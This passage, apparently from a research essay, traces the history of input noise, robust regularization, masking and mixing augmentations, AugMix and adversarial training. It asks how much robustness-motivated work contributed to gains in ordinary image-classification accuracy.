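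Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) altered training inputs more drastically than anyone else in this period, in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*. An autoencoder is a network that encodes an input and then reconstructs the input from the code. Vincent's team set a fixed share of each input's values, chosen at random, to zero and trained the autoencoder to restore the original. To do this, the network has to learn how the parts of an image depend on each other. The team then used the learned weights as the starting point for a deep classifier. They credit LeCun and Gallinari's group with using autoencoders to remove noise as early as 1987, though as an alternative to Hopfield's models of memory rather than to prepare a network for classification.

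### Why small noise acts as a penalty

Noise discourages a network from changing its output steeply between nearby inputs. Bishop made this exact for small noise and squared loss.

Take a network with a single output f(x), a target t, and error e = f(x) − t. Add noise ξ to the input, with mean zero, standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and no correlation between coordinates. To second order,

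f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + g·ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ.

Here g is the gradient, which gives the output's rate of change with each input, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Subtracting t, squaring, and dropping everything beyond second order in ξ gives

(f(x + ξ) − t)² ≈ e² + 2e(g·ξ) + (g·ξ)² + e ξᵀHξ.

The next step is to average over the noise. The term 2e(g·ξ) vanishes because the noise has mean zero. In the other two terms, products of different coordinates average to zero and squares average to σ², so that

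average loss ≈ e² + σ²‖g‖² + σ² e tr(H),

where tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ². Noise has thus added a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, plus a curvature term.

Webb had already derived this expression in 1993, as Bishop acknowledges. The curvature term can be negative, so an algorithm that minimized the expression directly might push that term down without limit. Bishop's main result is that, near the minimum, the term is negligible next to σ²‖g‖². The function with the lowest squared loss outputs, at each x, the average of the targets that occur there. Small noise shifts this function by only order σ², so the error e, averaged over the targets at x, is also of order σ². The curvature term multiplies this error by another factor of σ², which makes the term of order σ⁴. Individual errors can still be large, provided that they cancel on average at each x.

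The result holds exactly for a linear model, which has no curvature. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and σ = 0.1. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, its squared length is 9 + 16 = 25, and the penalty is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. A direct calculation gives the same value, since the noise changes the output by 3ξ₁ + 4ξ₂, which has variance 9 × 0.01 + 16 × 0.01 = 0.25. (Bishop puts a factor of ½ in front of the squared loss, which would make the penalty 0.125.) Halving both weights would reduce the penalty to 0.0625, so training with noise favors small weights unless large ones fit the data much better.

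The proof assumes plentiful data, small noise and a network flexible enough to output the average target everywhere, so it does not cover a network that overfits a small training set. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, published a year after Bishop's paper, also treats the penalties from input noise as related to but distinct from the usual regularizers. It also covers noise on the weights, which makes the output vary smoothly as the weights change, an effect somewhat related to the later interest in flat minima.

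In 2000 Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, put noise and distortion into one framework. Ordinary training treats the data as isolated points. They replaced each point xᵢ with a small cloud of points, its vicinity, all carrying the original label yᵢ, and minimized

(1/n) Σᵢ ∫ loss(f(x), yᵢ) dPᵢ(x),

where n is the number of examples and Pᵢ describes the cloud around xᵢ. Round clouds amount to input noise. For a linear model with squared loss they reproduce ridge regression, a method from 1970 that penalizes squared weights, as in the (3, 4) example. Clouds stretched in the direction of a rotation or a shift reproduce Tangent Prop.

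The clouds were meant to estimate the distribution behind the data better than isolated points can. With ten training examples from a breast cancer dataset, the best standard classifier tested had an error rate of 11.1 percent, while a linear classifier trained on clouds of varying width had a rate of 9.6 percent. With eighty examples, the rates were closer, at 4.0 and 3.7 percent. Tong and Koller had independently hinted at the same principle, according to the paper.

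### Protection against the worst case

Adding noise to the inputs changes the average loss. Robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics, instead optimizes the solution for the worst disturbance in a permitted set. Both approaches are closely related to the same standard regularizers.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved this for Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Put the training inputs in a table X, with a row for each example and a column for each feature, and the targets in a vector y. An adversary may add to column i any disturbance δᵢ of length at most cᵢ. Then, for any weights w, the greatest possible length of the error vector is

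‖y − Xw‖ + Σᵢ cᵢ|wᵢ|.

The proof takes a few lines. Call the original error vector r = y − Xw. The disturbances turn it into r − Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ, and by the triangle inequality this has length at most ‖r‖ + Σᵢ cᵢ|wᵢ|. The adversary reaches that bound by lining up every δᵢ with r and giving it the opposite sign to wᵢ, so that all the damage adds up. Choosing weights to withstand this adversary is therefore the same problem as choosing them with a Lasso penalty. (The usual Lasso squares the length of the error vector, which only changes the strength of the penalty.)

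If the adversary is limited only by the overall size of the disturbance, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the table's entries, the penalty is instead proportional to the length of w.

| Disturbance | Addition to the objective | Size for weights (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 in each input | σ²‖w‖², added to the mean squared error | 0.25 |
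| Worst case, each column by at most 0.1 | 0.1 × sum of absolute weights, added to the length of the error vector | 0.7 |
| Worst case, whole table by at most 0.1 | 0.1 × ‖w‖, added to the length of the error vector | 0.5 |

The equivalence also gives a reason why some coefficients in a Lasso solution are zero. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes the best strategy against such an adversary as relying only on the most stable features.

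The same three researchers treated classification in a companion paper, *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008). A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary and tries to leave a wide margin on either side. Suppose that no flat boundary classifies every training example correctly, so any choice leaves at least one example on the wrong side, and that an adversary has a total budget c for moving the examples. The adversary can do no better than spend the whole budget pushing that example further, which raises the loss by c‖w‖, the standard penalty.

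Xu and his co-authors concluded that they had established robustness as "the reason" why regularized support vector machines generalize well. They support this with a new proof that the method converges on the best classifier as data accumulate. But the older explanation, that the penalty limits the complexity of the classifier, still holds, so it would have been safer to call robustness "a reason". Xu and colleagues also show that a matching adversary exists for any penalty that is a norm, so finding one for a particular penalty is not very surprising. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) raises the related worry that the Lasso penalty is just an artifact of the chosen disturbances, and answers that the same set of disturbances also follows from a count of the nonzero weights.

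The order of events matters more for assigning credit. Ridge regression dates from 1970 and support vector machines in their familiar form from 1992, and Lasso was already widely used when Xu's team explained it. Statisticians and mainstream researchers had these regularizers before anyone proved that they protect against a worst case. Without robust optimization, an engineer interested only in test error would still have had all three. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) places the practical value of the equivalence between regularization and robustness in designing new algorithms that generalize well, which is a claim about future methods rather than the origin of the old regularizers.

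These theorems concern linear models, or models that are linear after a fixed transformation of the inputs. They don't show that random noise can replace worst-case perturbation of a deep network's inputs. Even in a linear model with d inputs and weights w, noise of standard deviation σ has a typical length of σ√d but moves the output by only about σ‖w‖, because most of it points in directions that barely affect the output. A worst-case perturbation of the same length moves the output by σ√d‖w‖, which is 28 times as far for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels. Making the noise 28 times stronger would compensate, but it would swamp most images, and Bishop's small-noise argument would no longer apply.

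### Papers that already used the word "robust"

Most of these precursors do not invoke robustness. The word does not appear in Bishop's paper, *Tangent Prop*, *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, or Koistinen and Holmstrom's experiments. The 2003 paper on elastic distortions uses it once, to say that learning algorithms tend to be "robust even to bugs".

By its stated goal, the autoencoder paper from Vincent's team is mainstream generalization research that uses robustness as a means. The team wanted a better starting point for deep networks and judged the result by classification error. A keyword search would count the paper as robustness research because it makes "robustness to partial destruction of the input" the criterion for a good internal code. But the team damaged inputs only while training the autoencoder, and then trained the classifier on undamaged, labeled examples. Anyone who still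 classes the paper as robustness research must remove the closest early relative of the masking augmentations from the history of techniques developed without a robustness goal.

The same problem applies to input noise, though less strongly. Reed and Marks report that input noise improves fault tolerance as well as generalization, so a researcher concerned with failing components could also have discovered it.

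The work on support vector machines is harder to categorize. Xu and colleagues distinguish their sense of robustness from that of robust statistics, which studies how an estimate behaves when the assumed model is slightly wrong, and from stability research, which studies how much the result changes when one training example is missing. Their reasons for planning against the worst case are mixed, and include images that change slightly, measurements taken in a hurry, and spammers who alter their messages to get past a filter. The last is a security motive, and it appeared five years before the paper on adversarial examples in deep networks. How we categorize this work matters little, because it mainly explained a classifier that people already had.

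### From old ideas to later variants

Input noise, distorted copies, crops and mirror images were all in use before robustness became a popular topic in deep learning, and the people who introduced them mostly had too little data and wanted lower error. This is strong evidence that these random perturbation techniques would exist even without safety-motivated researchers, a robustness goal, or adversarial examples.

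The existence of an older technique is much weaker evidence that somebody would soon have found the later variants. Techniques that train on altered inputs can have quite different effects. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* says that denoising autoencoders use the same principle as Sietsma and Dow's noise. But Vincent and colleagues had stressed that erasing part of an input destroys a lot of information, whereas Bishop's theory covers small additive noise. In their experience, autoencoders with an ordinary penalty on the weights did not give the same jump in performance as denoising autoencoders did. If that is right, the older technique would not have made up for the absence of the newer one.

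The dates are also hard to interpret, because a long gap can mean that the next step wasn't obvious or that few people were looking for it. Eighteen years passed between Holmstrom and Koistinen's report on noise and the denoising autoencoder, but few people were working on neural networks for much of that time. Simard and colleagues recall that in 2000 the organizers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. The field grew enormously after AlexNet, so a step that took eighteen years in the 1990s and 2000s might have taken two or three in the 2010s.

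Hindsight also makes the path from earlier ideas to current techniques look more direct than it was, because people look for precursors of the techniques that succeeded and not for ideas from the 1990s that looked just as promising but led nowhere.

Some of the ingredients for later techniques existed years earlier. Before 2008, several groups had trained linear classifiers against an adversary who disturbs every example to the limit at once. Xu's team rejected this set-up as too conservative, but it resembles the later adversarial training of neural networks. The mathematics was available, but researchers also needed a reason to apply it to deep networks. They could easily try another random alteration on any benchmark, so the yearly chance of rediscovering a new variant of that kind was probably well above Clancy's 2 to 3 percent. Computing the worst alteration for every image took several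 times as much computation as ordinary training, and far fewer people had a reason to do it unless they already had an attacker or an adversarial example in mind.

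## Did robustness research produce the mixing and masking augmentations?

Between August 2017 and January 2018, five teams posted papers on augmentations stranger than the crops and distortions of earlier decades. Two teams blanked out part of each training image, and three blended pairs of training examples. These techniques lower the error on ordinary photographs, and several of the papers also claim gains in robustness, so the techniques could be examples of robustness research improving capabilities. Most of the evidence suggests that they came from mainstream work on generalization, though the origins of mixup and a later technique, AugMix, are harder to attribute.

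### Masking

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, covered a randomly placed square of each training image with zeros. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, filled a rectangle of random size and shape with random pixel values in about half of the images. Both teams wanted to reduce overfitting and to help networks recognize partly hidden objects. A network that identifies cats only by their faces will fail when something covers the face, and masking during training forces it to use the rest of the cat.

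The two papers look like independent discoveries of the same technique. If either team had given up, the field would still have had the same result the same month. The preprint server numbers papers in order of arrival, and these two are 344 places apart, so they probably arrived within a day or two of each other. One team worked in Guelph, Canada, and the other in Xiamen and Sydney. The versions revised that November still do not cite each other, and DeVries and Taylor still believed that nobody had applied such masking directly to training a classifier. Both teams tested a wide version of ResNet on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Cutout reduced the test error from 3.87 to 3.08 percent, and Random Erasing from 3.80 to 3.08 percent.

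Others were working on similar ideas. DeVries and Taylor mention a 2011 project that drew scratches and scribbles over handwritten characters, and "context encoders", which learn to fill in a missing region of an image. The first version of DeVries and Taylor's method hid the parts of an image that the network responded to most strongly, but random squares worked just as well. Zhong and colleagues compared their method, which hides random rectangles, with a detector trained against a second network that selected what to hide. Random rectangles scored slightly higher on a standard detection test (71.5 against 71.0), so masking did not need an adversary to work.

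DeVries and Taylor ask why nobody had published such a simple idea before, and suggest that it works only if the network is also trained on some images that are mostly intact. The details do seem to matter. When Zhong's team erased rectangles, the error on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.17 percent to 4.31 percent. Erasing scattered single pixels instead raised it to as much as 6.38 percent, and replacing scattered pixels with random values also made it worse. The older methods of adding noise to individual inputs would therefore have been a poor substitute here.

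Masking is partly robustness research because its stated goal is to handle hidden objects, which are a kind of unusual input. When Zhong's team covered half of each test image, a network trained with Random Erasing got 56 percent wrong, compared with 75 percent for an ordinary network. But objects are often hidden in ordinary test data too. Members of the team had worked on person re-identification, the task of recognizing the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras, where people routinely walk behind things. On one such dataset, Random Erasing raised the share of correct first matches from 49.9 to 58.1 percent, so an engineer who cared only about that number would have had a good reason to try it. Neither paper cites any work on adversarial examples.

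### Mixing

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, trained networks on weighted averages of two examples:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two random training images, yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels as lists of probabilities, and λ is a random weight between 0 and 1. Suppose xᵢ shows a cat and has label (1, 0), xⱼ shows a dog and has label (0, 1), and λ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, and the new label is (0.7, 0.3). The usual loss for this label is −0.7 ln p(cat) − 0.3 ln p(dog). This loss is 0.61 if the network outputs (0.7, 0.3), but 0.76 if it outputs the more confident (0.9, 0.1). The network therefore learns to change its answer gradually between examples.

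The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α is small, λ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so most images are barely mixed. When α is 1, every value of λ is equally likely. The method extends *Vicinal Risk Minimization* by changing the label along with the image.

Of the five papers, only *mixup* has a clear connection to adversarial examples. Its abstract presents the method as a way to reduce both memorization and sensitivity to adversarial examples. To test memorization, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. A network trained in the ordinary way memorized the false labels and had a test error of 44.6 percent. The error was 15.5 percent with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and 12.7 percent with mixup.

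The results on adversarial examples were much weaker. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, an attack that takes a single step along the gradient made an ordinary network misclassify 90.7 percent of images, compared with 75.2 percent for a mixup network. A ten-step attack raised the error rates to 99.9 and 99.6 percent. Mixup helped more when the ten-step attack was computed on a different network, reducing errors from 57.3 to 40.9 percent. It also cut the error of a 50-layer ResNet on unaltered images from 23.6 to 22.1 percent, so researchers might have adopted it for accuracy even though it was a poor defense against a determined attacker.

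Tokozume, Ushiku and Harada (2017), at the University of Tokyo, reached almost the same method from sound recognition. In *Learning from Between-class Examples for Deep Sound Recognition*, they mixed two recordings, such as a barking dog and rain, and trained a network to output the proportions. Mixing is natural with sound because two sounds played together are still a sound. Others had already mixed recordings to enlarge their training data, but without using the proportions as a label. In *Between-class Learning for Image Classification* (2017), the group then applied the method to photographs. Two superimposed photographs make little sense to a person, but the group argued that image networks treat their inputs somewhat like waves. Their simplest version uses mixup's formula, with every λ equally likely and the two images always from different classes. They wanted better generalization,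 and expected the method to push the classes further apart inside the network.

Inoue (2018), in *Data Augmentation by Pairing Samples for Images Classification*, averaged two images and kept the label of the first. He wanted to improve accuracy, especially with little data. With only 100 CIFAR-10 images per class, his method, SamplePairing, cut the error from 43.1 to 31.0 percent. Each averaged image appears equally often with either label, so the network learns much the same thing as it would from a half-and-half label. Inoue tried both kinds of label and found no clear difference.

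### Dates, aims and authors

| Technique | First preprint | Stated aim | Authors and their other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | August 2017 | Less overfitting; recognizing partly hidden objects | University of Guelph; had earlier interpolated between examples of the same class |
| Random Erasing | August 2017 | Less overfitting; recognizing partly hidden objects | Xiamen University and University of Technology Sydney; person re-identification |
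| mixup | October 2017 | Less memorization and less sensitivity to adversarial examples | MIT and Facebook; two of the four had written on adversarial robustness |
| Between-Class learning | November 2017 (image results presented in July) | Better generalization | University of Tokyo and the research institute RIKEN; sound recognition |
| SamplePairing | January 2018 | Accuracy, especially with little data | IBM Research, Tokyo |
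| CutMix | May 2019 | Better classification and localization of objects | Mostly the South Korean company Naver; also evaluated robustness |

The three mixing teams submitted their work to the same conference, so none of them had long to copy another's preprint. Inoue cites the other two and says that he developed his method "totally independently". Tokozume and colleagues say in a footnote that they presented their first image results on 26 July 2017, three months before *mixup* appeared on 25 October. The *mixup* paper cites Random Erasing as a routine augmentation but mentions neither of the other mixing methods. These claims come from people with an interest in priority, and someone could have heard about the July presentation. Still, the three teams used different labels and mixing weights and explained their methods differently, as you would expect if they had worked separately.

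The results are also close enough for one method to replace another. Two teams trained the same large network, a ResNeXt-101, on ImageNet, where ordinary training gave an error of 20.4 percent. Mixup reduced it to 19.8 percent after 90 passes through the data, and Between-Class learning reduced it to 19.9 percent after 100. Mixup therefore gained 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training, but if only Between-Class learning had existed, the error would have been only about 0.1 points higher than with mixup.

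Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) explicitly based *CutMix* on Cutout, Random Erasing and mixup. They thought that blank patches wasted pixels and that blended images looked unnatural, so they replaced part of each image with a patch from another training image. If the patch covers 40 percent of a dog picture and comes from a cat picture, the label becomes 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat. In November 2018, Takahashi, Matsubara and Uehara had already posted a very similar technique for cropping images and patching them together.

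Yun and colleagues also compared several alternatives on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet:

| Technique | Clean error (percent) | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.7 | – |
| Cutout | 22.9 | 0.8 |
| mixup | 22.6 | 1.1 |
| Stochastic depth | 22.5 | 1.2 |
| DropBlock | 21.9 | 1.8 |
| CutMix | 21.4 | 2.3 |

Stochastic depth skips random blocks of layers during training and leaves the images unchanged, yet it did slightly better than mixup or Cutout. DropBlock masks the network's internal features. CutMix gained 2.3 points over ordinary training but only about half a point over DropBlock, whose figure comes from its own paper and a slightly shorter training run. Without CutMix, the field might have lost more than that half point, because techniques can be combined. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, ShakeDrop, which adds noise inside the network, had an error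 of 15.1 percent, and adding CutMix lowered it to 13.8 percent.

### From AutoAugment to AugMix

Other researchers combined many simple, existing alterations. AutoAugment (2018), by Ekin Cubuk, Barret Zoph and three co-authors, searches for a "policy", which *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) defines as a composition of image distortion functions. AutoAugment aims for the best performance on the task itself, so it belongs to mainstream generalization research. RandAugment (2019) uses the same distortions but replaces most of the search with a single setting for their strength.

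Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted networks to cope with corruptions that they had never seen in training. They had a specific obstacle in mind. A network trained on one type of blur tends to memorize that blur and to fail on others, so the training images need variety. But a long series of distortions soon makes an image unrecognizable. AugMix gets around this by averaging several short series:

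1. Pick one to three operations at random, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of color levels, and apply them one after another. This is a chain. Make three chains, each starting from the original image.
2. Average the three resulting images, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original image, using another random weight.
4. Repeat the whole procedure to get a second altered version.

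Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 in the original image and 120, 80 and 150 after the three chains. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 60 + 24 + 30 = 114. If the original then gets a weight of 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 114 = 108.4, which is close to the original 100.

The network then makes a prediction for the original and for each altered version, and training penalizes disagreement between the three:

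loss = ordinary loss on the original + λ × JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/M), of the three predictions from their mean M. If the network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in a choice between cat and dog, M is (0.7, 0.3) and the JS divergence is about 0.11. It is zero if the three predictions agree.

Lower is better for every figure in the next table. The CIFAR-10 figures are error rates averaged over four networks. The ImageNet figures are for a 50-layer ResNet, and its corruption score is its error as a percentage of AlexNet's.

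| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4 | 29.0 | 23.9 | 80.6 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 | – | – |
| mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | – | – |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | – | – |
| AutoAugment (reduced) | 5.0 | 26.0 | 22.8 | 72.7 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 27.2 | – | – |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 | 68.4 |

AugMix more than halved the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, while its clean error was about the same as with other augmentations. On ImageNet it lowered the clean error by 1.5 points compared with ordinary training, but by only 0.4 compared with AutoAugment. Even that comparison favors AugMix, because the AugMix team had removed some of AutoAugment's operations. The AugMix network was also trained for 180 passes through the data, probably twice as many as the baseline. The extra training is unlikely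 to explain the gain, because the same type of network did not improve when Zhang and colleagues trained it in the ordinary way for 200 passes instead of 90.

Cutout and CutMix lowered the clean error on CIFAR-10 but slightly raised the error on corrupted images. Yun's team reports that CutMix improves robustness to corruption, but it did not do so in this test. A researcher choosing augmentations by their corruption score would have rejected both Cutout and CutMix, so it is hard to see them as by-products of research on robustness to noise and blur.

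AugMix draws heavily on mainstream work. Hendrycks and colleagues took its operations from AutoAugment, and when they tested the parts separately on one network, random chains of these operations alone reduced the error on corrupted images from 26.9 to 17.0 percent. Mixing the chains and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 11.2 percent, so nearly two thirds of the total improvement came from applying the borrowed operations at random.

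The robustness benchmark did shape the design in one respect. The team removed AutoAugment's contrast, color, brightness, sharpness and Cutout operations because they overlapped with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and training on them would have given the network an unfair advantage. Someone trying only to minimize error on clean images would not have had that reason to remove them.

Patch Gaussian (2019), which adds noise to a random patch of each image, also came from robustness research, and its paper's title describes improving robustness "without sacrificing accuracy". Because the test included Gaussian noise, Hendrycks's team tried a version with a different kind of noise. After they tuned it over 30 settings, it improved the corruption score to 74.3, but its clean error was 24.5 percent, slightly worse than with ordinary training. This result doesn't show how well the original version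 works, but it suggests that a technique built for a robustness benchmark doesn't necessarily improve general capabilities.

### One group of people, two literatures

Cubuk, Zoph and Quoc Le co-wrote *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* and worked on AutoAugment a year later. Cubuk and Zoph then worked on AugMix. Jonathon Shlens, a co-author of the 2014 paper on adversarial training, joined the three of them for RandAugment. Cubuk also worked on Patch Gaussian with Justin Gilmer, who had led the critique of adversarial defenses and also co-wrote AugMix.

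Researchers outside Google also worked on both augmentation and robustness. Two of mixup's authors, Moustapha Cisse and Yann Dauphin, had published a method for resisting adversarial examples earlier in 2017. All six CutMix authors also wrote a 2019 workshop paper on how techniques like CutMix affect robustness and uncertainty.

Robustness and augmentation research therefore didn't come from two separate communities, one of which handed its inventions to the other. The AutoAugment researchers may have learned something from adversarial examples that later helped them with augmentation, and we can't rule this out from their papers.

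The Guelph, Xiamen and Sydney teams, the University of Tokyo team and Inoue at IBM show no such connection with adversarial robustness, yet they found masking and mixing at the same time as, or before, the researchers who had one. Inventing a technique about as good as mixup therefore did not require whatever Cisse and Dauphin learned from studying attacks.

### The three comparisons

Without safety-motivated researchers, masking, mixing, CutMix, AutoAugment and RandAugment would very probably all have appeared at about the same time. None of the masking or mixing papers cites large-scale risk from AI as a reason for the work. Even if one author privately had that motive and the paper had never been written, the duplicate papers would still have introduced the method. AugMix is the exception, since Dan Hendrycks was one of its two lead authors. The other lead author and the Google co-authors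 might have built something similar, but perhaps not soon. Without AugMix, corruption robustness would have been much lower, while clean accuracy on ImageNet would have been at most a few tenths of a percentage point lower, judging by the comparison with AutoAugment.

AugMix and Patch Gaussian would have had no purpose without robustness as a goal. Mixup might not have been developed either, though it was also motivated by concern about memorization. If it hadn't, Between-Class learning and SamplePairing would have taken its place. Masking is less certain, because both teams that developed it wanted to handle hidden objects. But they also wanted to reduce overfitting, and anyone trying to match pedestrians across cameras would have met the same problem in ordinary test data. Masking would probably still have been developed, possibly somewhat later.

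If nobody had noticed adversarial examples, the mixing and masking augmentations would have changed very little. Mixup would have had one stated motivation instead of two. AugMix would have kept most of its parts and its main purpose, which is to withstand corruption. Its consistency loss resembles a 2018 defense against adversarial examples, but Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a mainstream precursor from 2014.

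## Would training on adversarial examples have arisen without the study of attacks?

Adversarial training is the technique most likely to have depended on robustness research. Several teams invented masking and mixing independently, but the main versions of adversarial training that improved accuracy on ordinary data all descend from the 2013 and 2014 papers on adversarial examples. These gains need explaining, because adversarial training has made ordinary accuracy worse more often than not.

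### The worst case and the average case

In ordinary training, an algorithm looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) over the training examples small. Adversarial training adds an opponent who may change each input x by a perturbation δ of limited size. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, credit Aleksander Madry's group with the formulation that is now standard:

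min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization finds the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Each adjustment changes the network, so the algorithm has to keep computing new perturbations.

A linear model shows how much this differs from adding random noise. Take the earlier model with weights (3, 4), whose length ‖w‖ is 5, and suppose its output on some example is too high by 1. An opponent who can move the input by a distance of 0.1 will move it in the direction of the weights. This raises the output by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the squared loss from 1 to (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each input sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it, so the average squared loss is only 1 + 0.01 × 25 = 1.25.

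For any error e, the losses are

worst case: (|e| + ε‖w‖)² = e² + 2ε|e|‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²

random noise, on average: e² + σ²‖w‖².

If ε and σ are equal, the difference is 2ε|e|‖w‖, which is 1 in the example. This term is zero when the model fits an example exactly and grows with the error, so worst-case training adds the most loss to examples that the model already gets wrong. The comparison also favors noise, because in a model with the same ‖w‖ but 784 inputs, random noise of total length 0.1 would raise the average loss from 1 to only 1.0003.

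For a deep network, the exact worst case is usually out of reach. Szegedy and colleagues approximated it with a slow search for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

If the gradient at three pixels is (0.2, −0.01, 0.5) and ε is 0.1, the pixels change by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the loss rises by about 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.01 + 0.5) = 0.071. Over thousands of pixels, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Stronger attacks take several smaller steps and bring the image back within the permitted distance whenever a step exceeds it.

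### The first gains, on small problems

Szegedy and colleagues saw at once that adversarial examples might be useful for training. They argued that ordinary distortions are inefficient because they come from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the network has learned. They proposed generating examples from the network's current weaknesses instead. They compared this with hard-negative mining, an existing computer vision practice of finding examples a model gets wrong and giving them more weight in the next round of training.

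"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) tested training on adversarial examples on MNIST, using a pool of examples that was continually refreshed. A small network's test error fell from about 1.6 percent to below 1.2 percent, compared with around 1.3 percent for carefully applied dropout. The method helped only when perturbations were generated for each layer's output.

Mainstream researchers might have reached adversarial training through hard-negative mining, but that method selects hard examples from existing images. To try creating hard examples very close to easy ones, researchers would have needed some reason to think such examples existed, and before 2013 they usually assumed there were none.

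Goodfellow and colleagues mainly wanted to explain adversarial examples, but they also tested whether training on them adds anything to dropout. They weighted clean and attacked images equally in the loss, and the error of a network that already used dropout fell from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted without adversarial training and misclassified 1.14 percent of the test digits. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.78 percent over five runs.

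The measured gain at the larger size was therefore 0.36 percentage points. But a different type of network, tuned with dropout, had already reached 0.79 percent error under the same rules, which forbid using the arrangement of the pixels. Without adversarial training, the record would have been about 0.01 percentage points worse.

The nearest mainstream regularizer was a poor substitute for adversarial training in that network. For a linear classifier, adversarial training resembles Lasso's penalty on the absolute values of the weights. When Goodfellow's team applied such a penalty to the first layer of the deep network, even a small one left the training error above 5 percent, and smaller ones did not help. They point out that the adversarial penalty can fade once the network classifies an example confidently, whereas the ordinary penalty does not. Networks trained with random noise still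 misclassified 86 to 90 percent of adversarial examples, compared with 18 percent after adversarial training. But these figures are for attacked images, and a technique that fails as a defense can still improve accuracy on clean images.

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) used the same idea for a mainstream purpose. The goal of *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* was to make a model's output vary smoothly around every observed input. The method looks for the small perturbation r that most changes the network's own predictions:

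penalty = max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of KL[ p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x + r) ],

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose that a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and 0.6 after the perturbation, with "dog" as the only alternative. The penalty is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The calculation never uses the correct label, so it also works on unlabeled images. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, reported state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of house numbers when only some of the images had labels. According to *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Miyato's team also compared the method with random perturbations and concluded that the adversarial direction was important.

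Virtual adversarial training is mainstream generalization research in its stated goal, but the method is hard to imagine without adversarial examples. Replacing its smoothness term with a loss on the correct label gives the adversarial objective that Goodfellow's team had already used.

### Why clean accuracy usually fell

These early gains came from small datasets or large collections of unlabeled images. On larger labeled datasets, adversarial training generally reduced accuracy on unmodified images. Xie and colleagues cite drops of about 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. They saw a smaller drop in their own test, where EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized image classifier, scored 81.7 percent on ImageNet after ordinary training and 78.2 percent after training only on adversarial examples.

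Researchers disagreed about why robustness and accuracy conflict. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that the conflict is provably unavoidable because robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features. Others blamed a shortage of training data. Xie's team suspected that adversarial images have different statistics from clean ones, so training on adversarial images prepares a network poorly for clean ones.

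Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness still conflict. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that a 50-layer ResNet reached 64.0 percent clean accuracy on ImageNet after standard adversarial training and 65.5 percent with an improved method. In the experiments by Xie's team, the same type of network reached 76.7 percent after ordinary training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) is another attempt to reconcile the two goals. As a defense, then, adversarial training has mostly reduced general capabilities, and there would be little spillover if nobody had changed the method.

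### What turned the loss into a gain

Xie and colleagues set aside defense and asked whether adversarial examples could raise accuracy on clean images. Their method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds of image:

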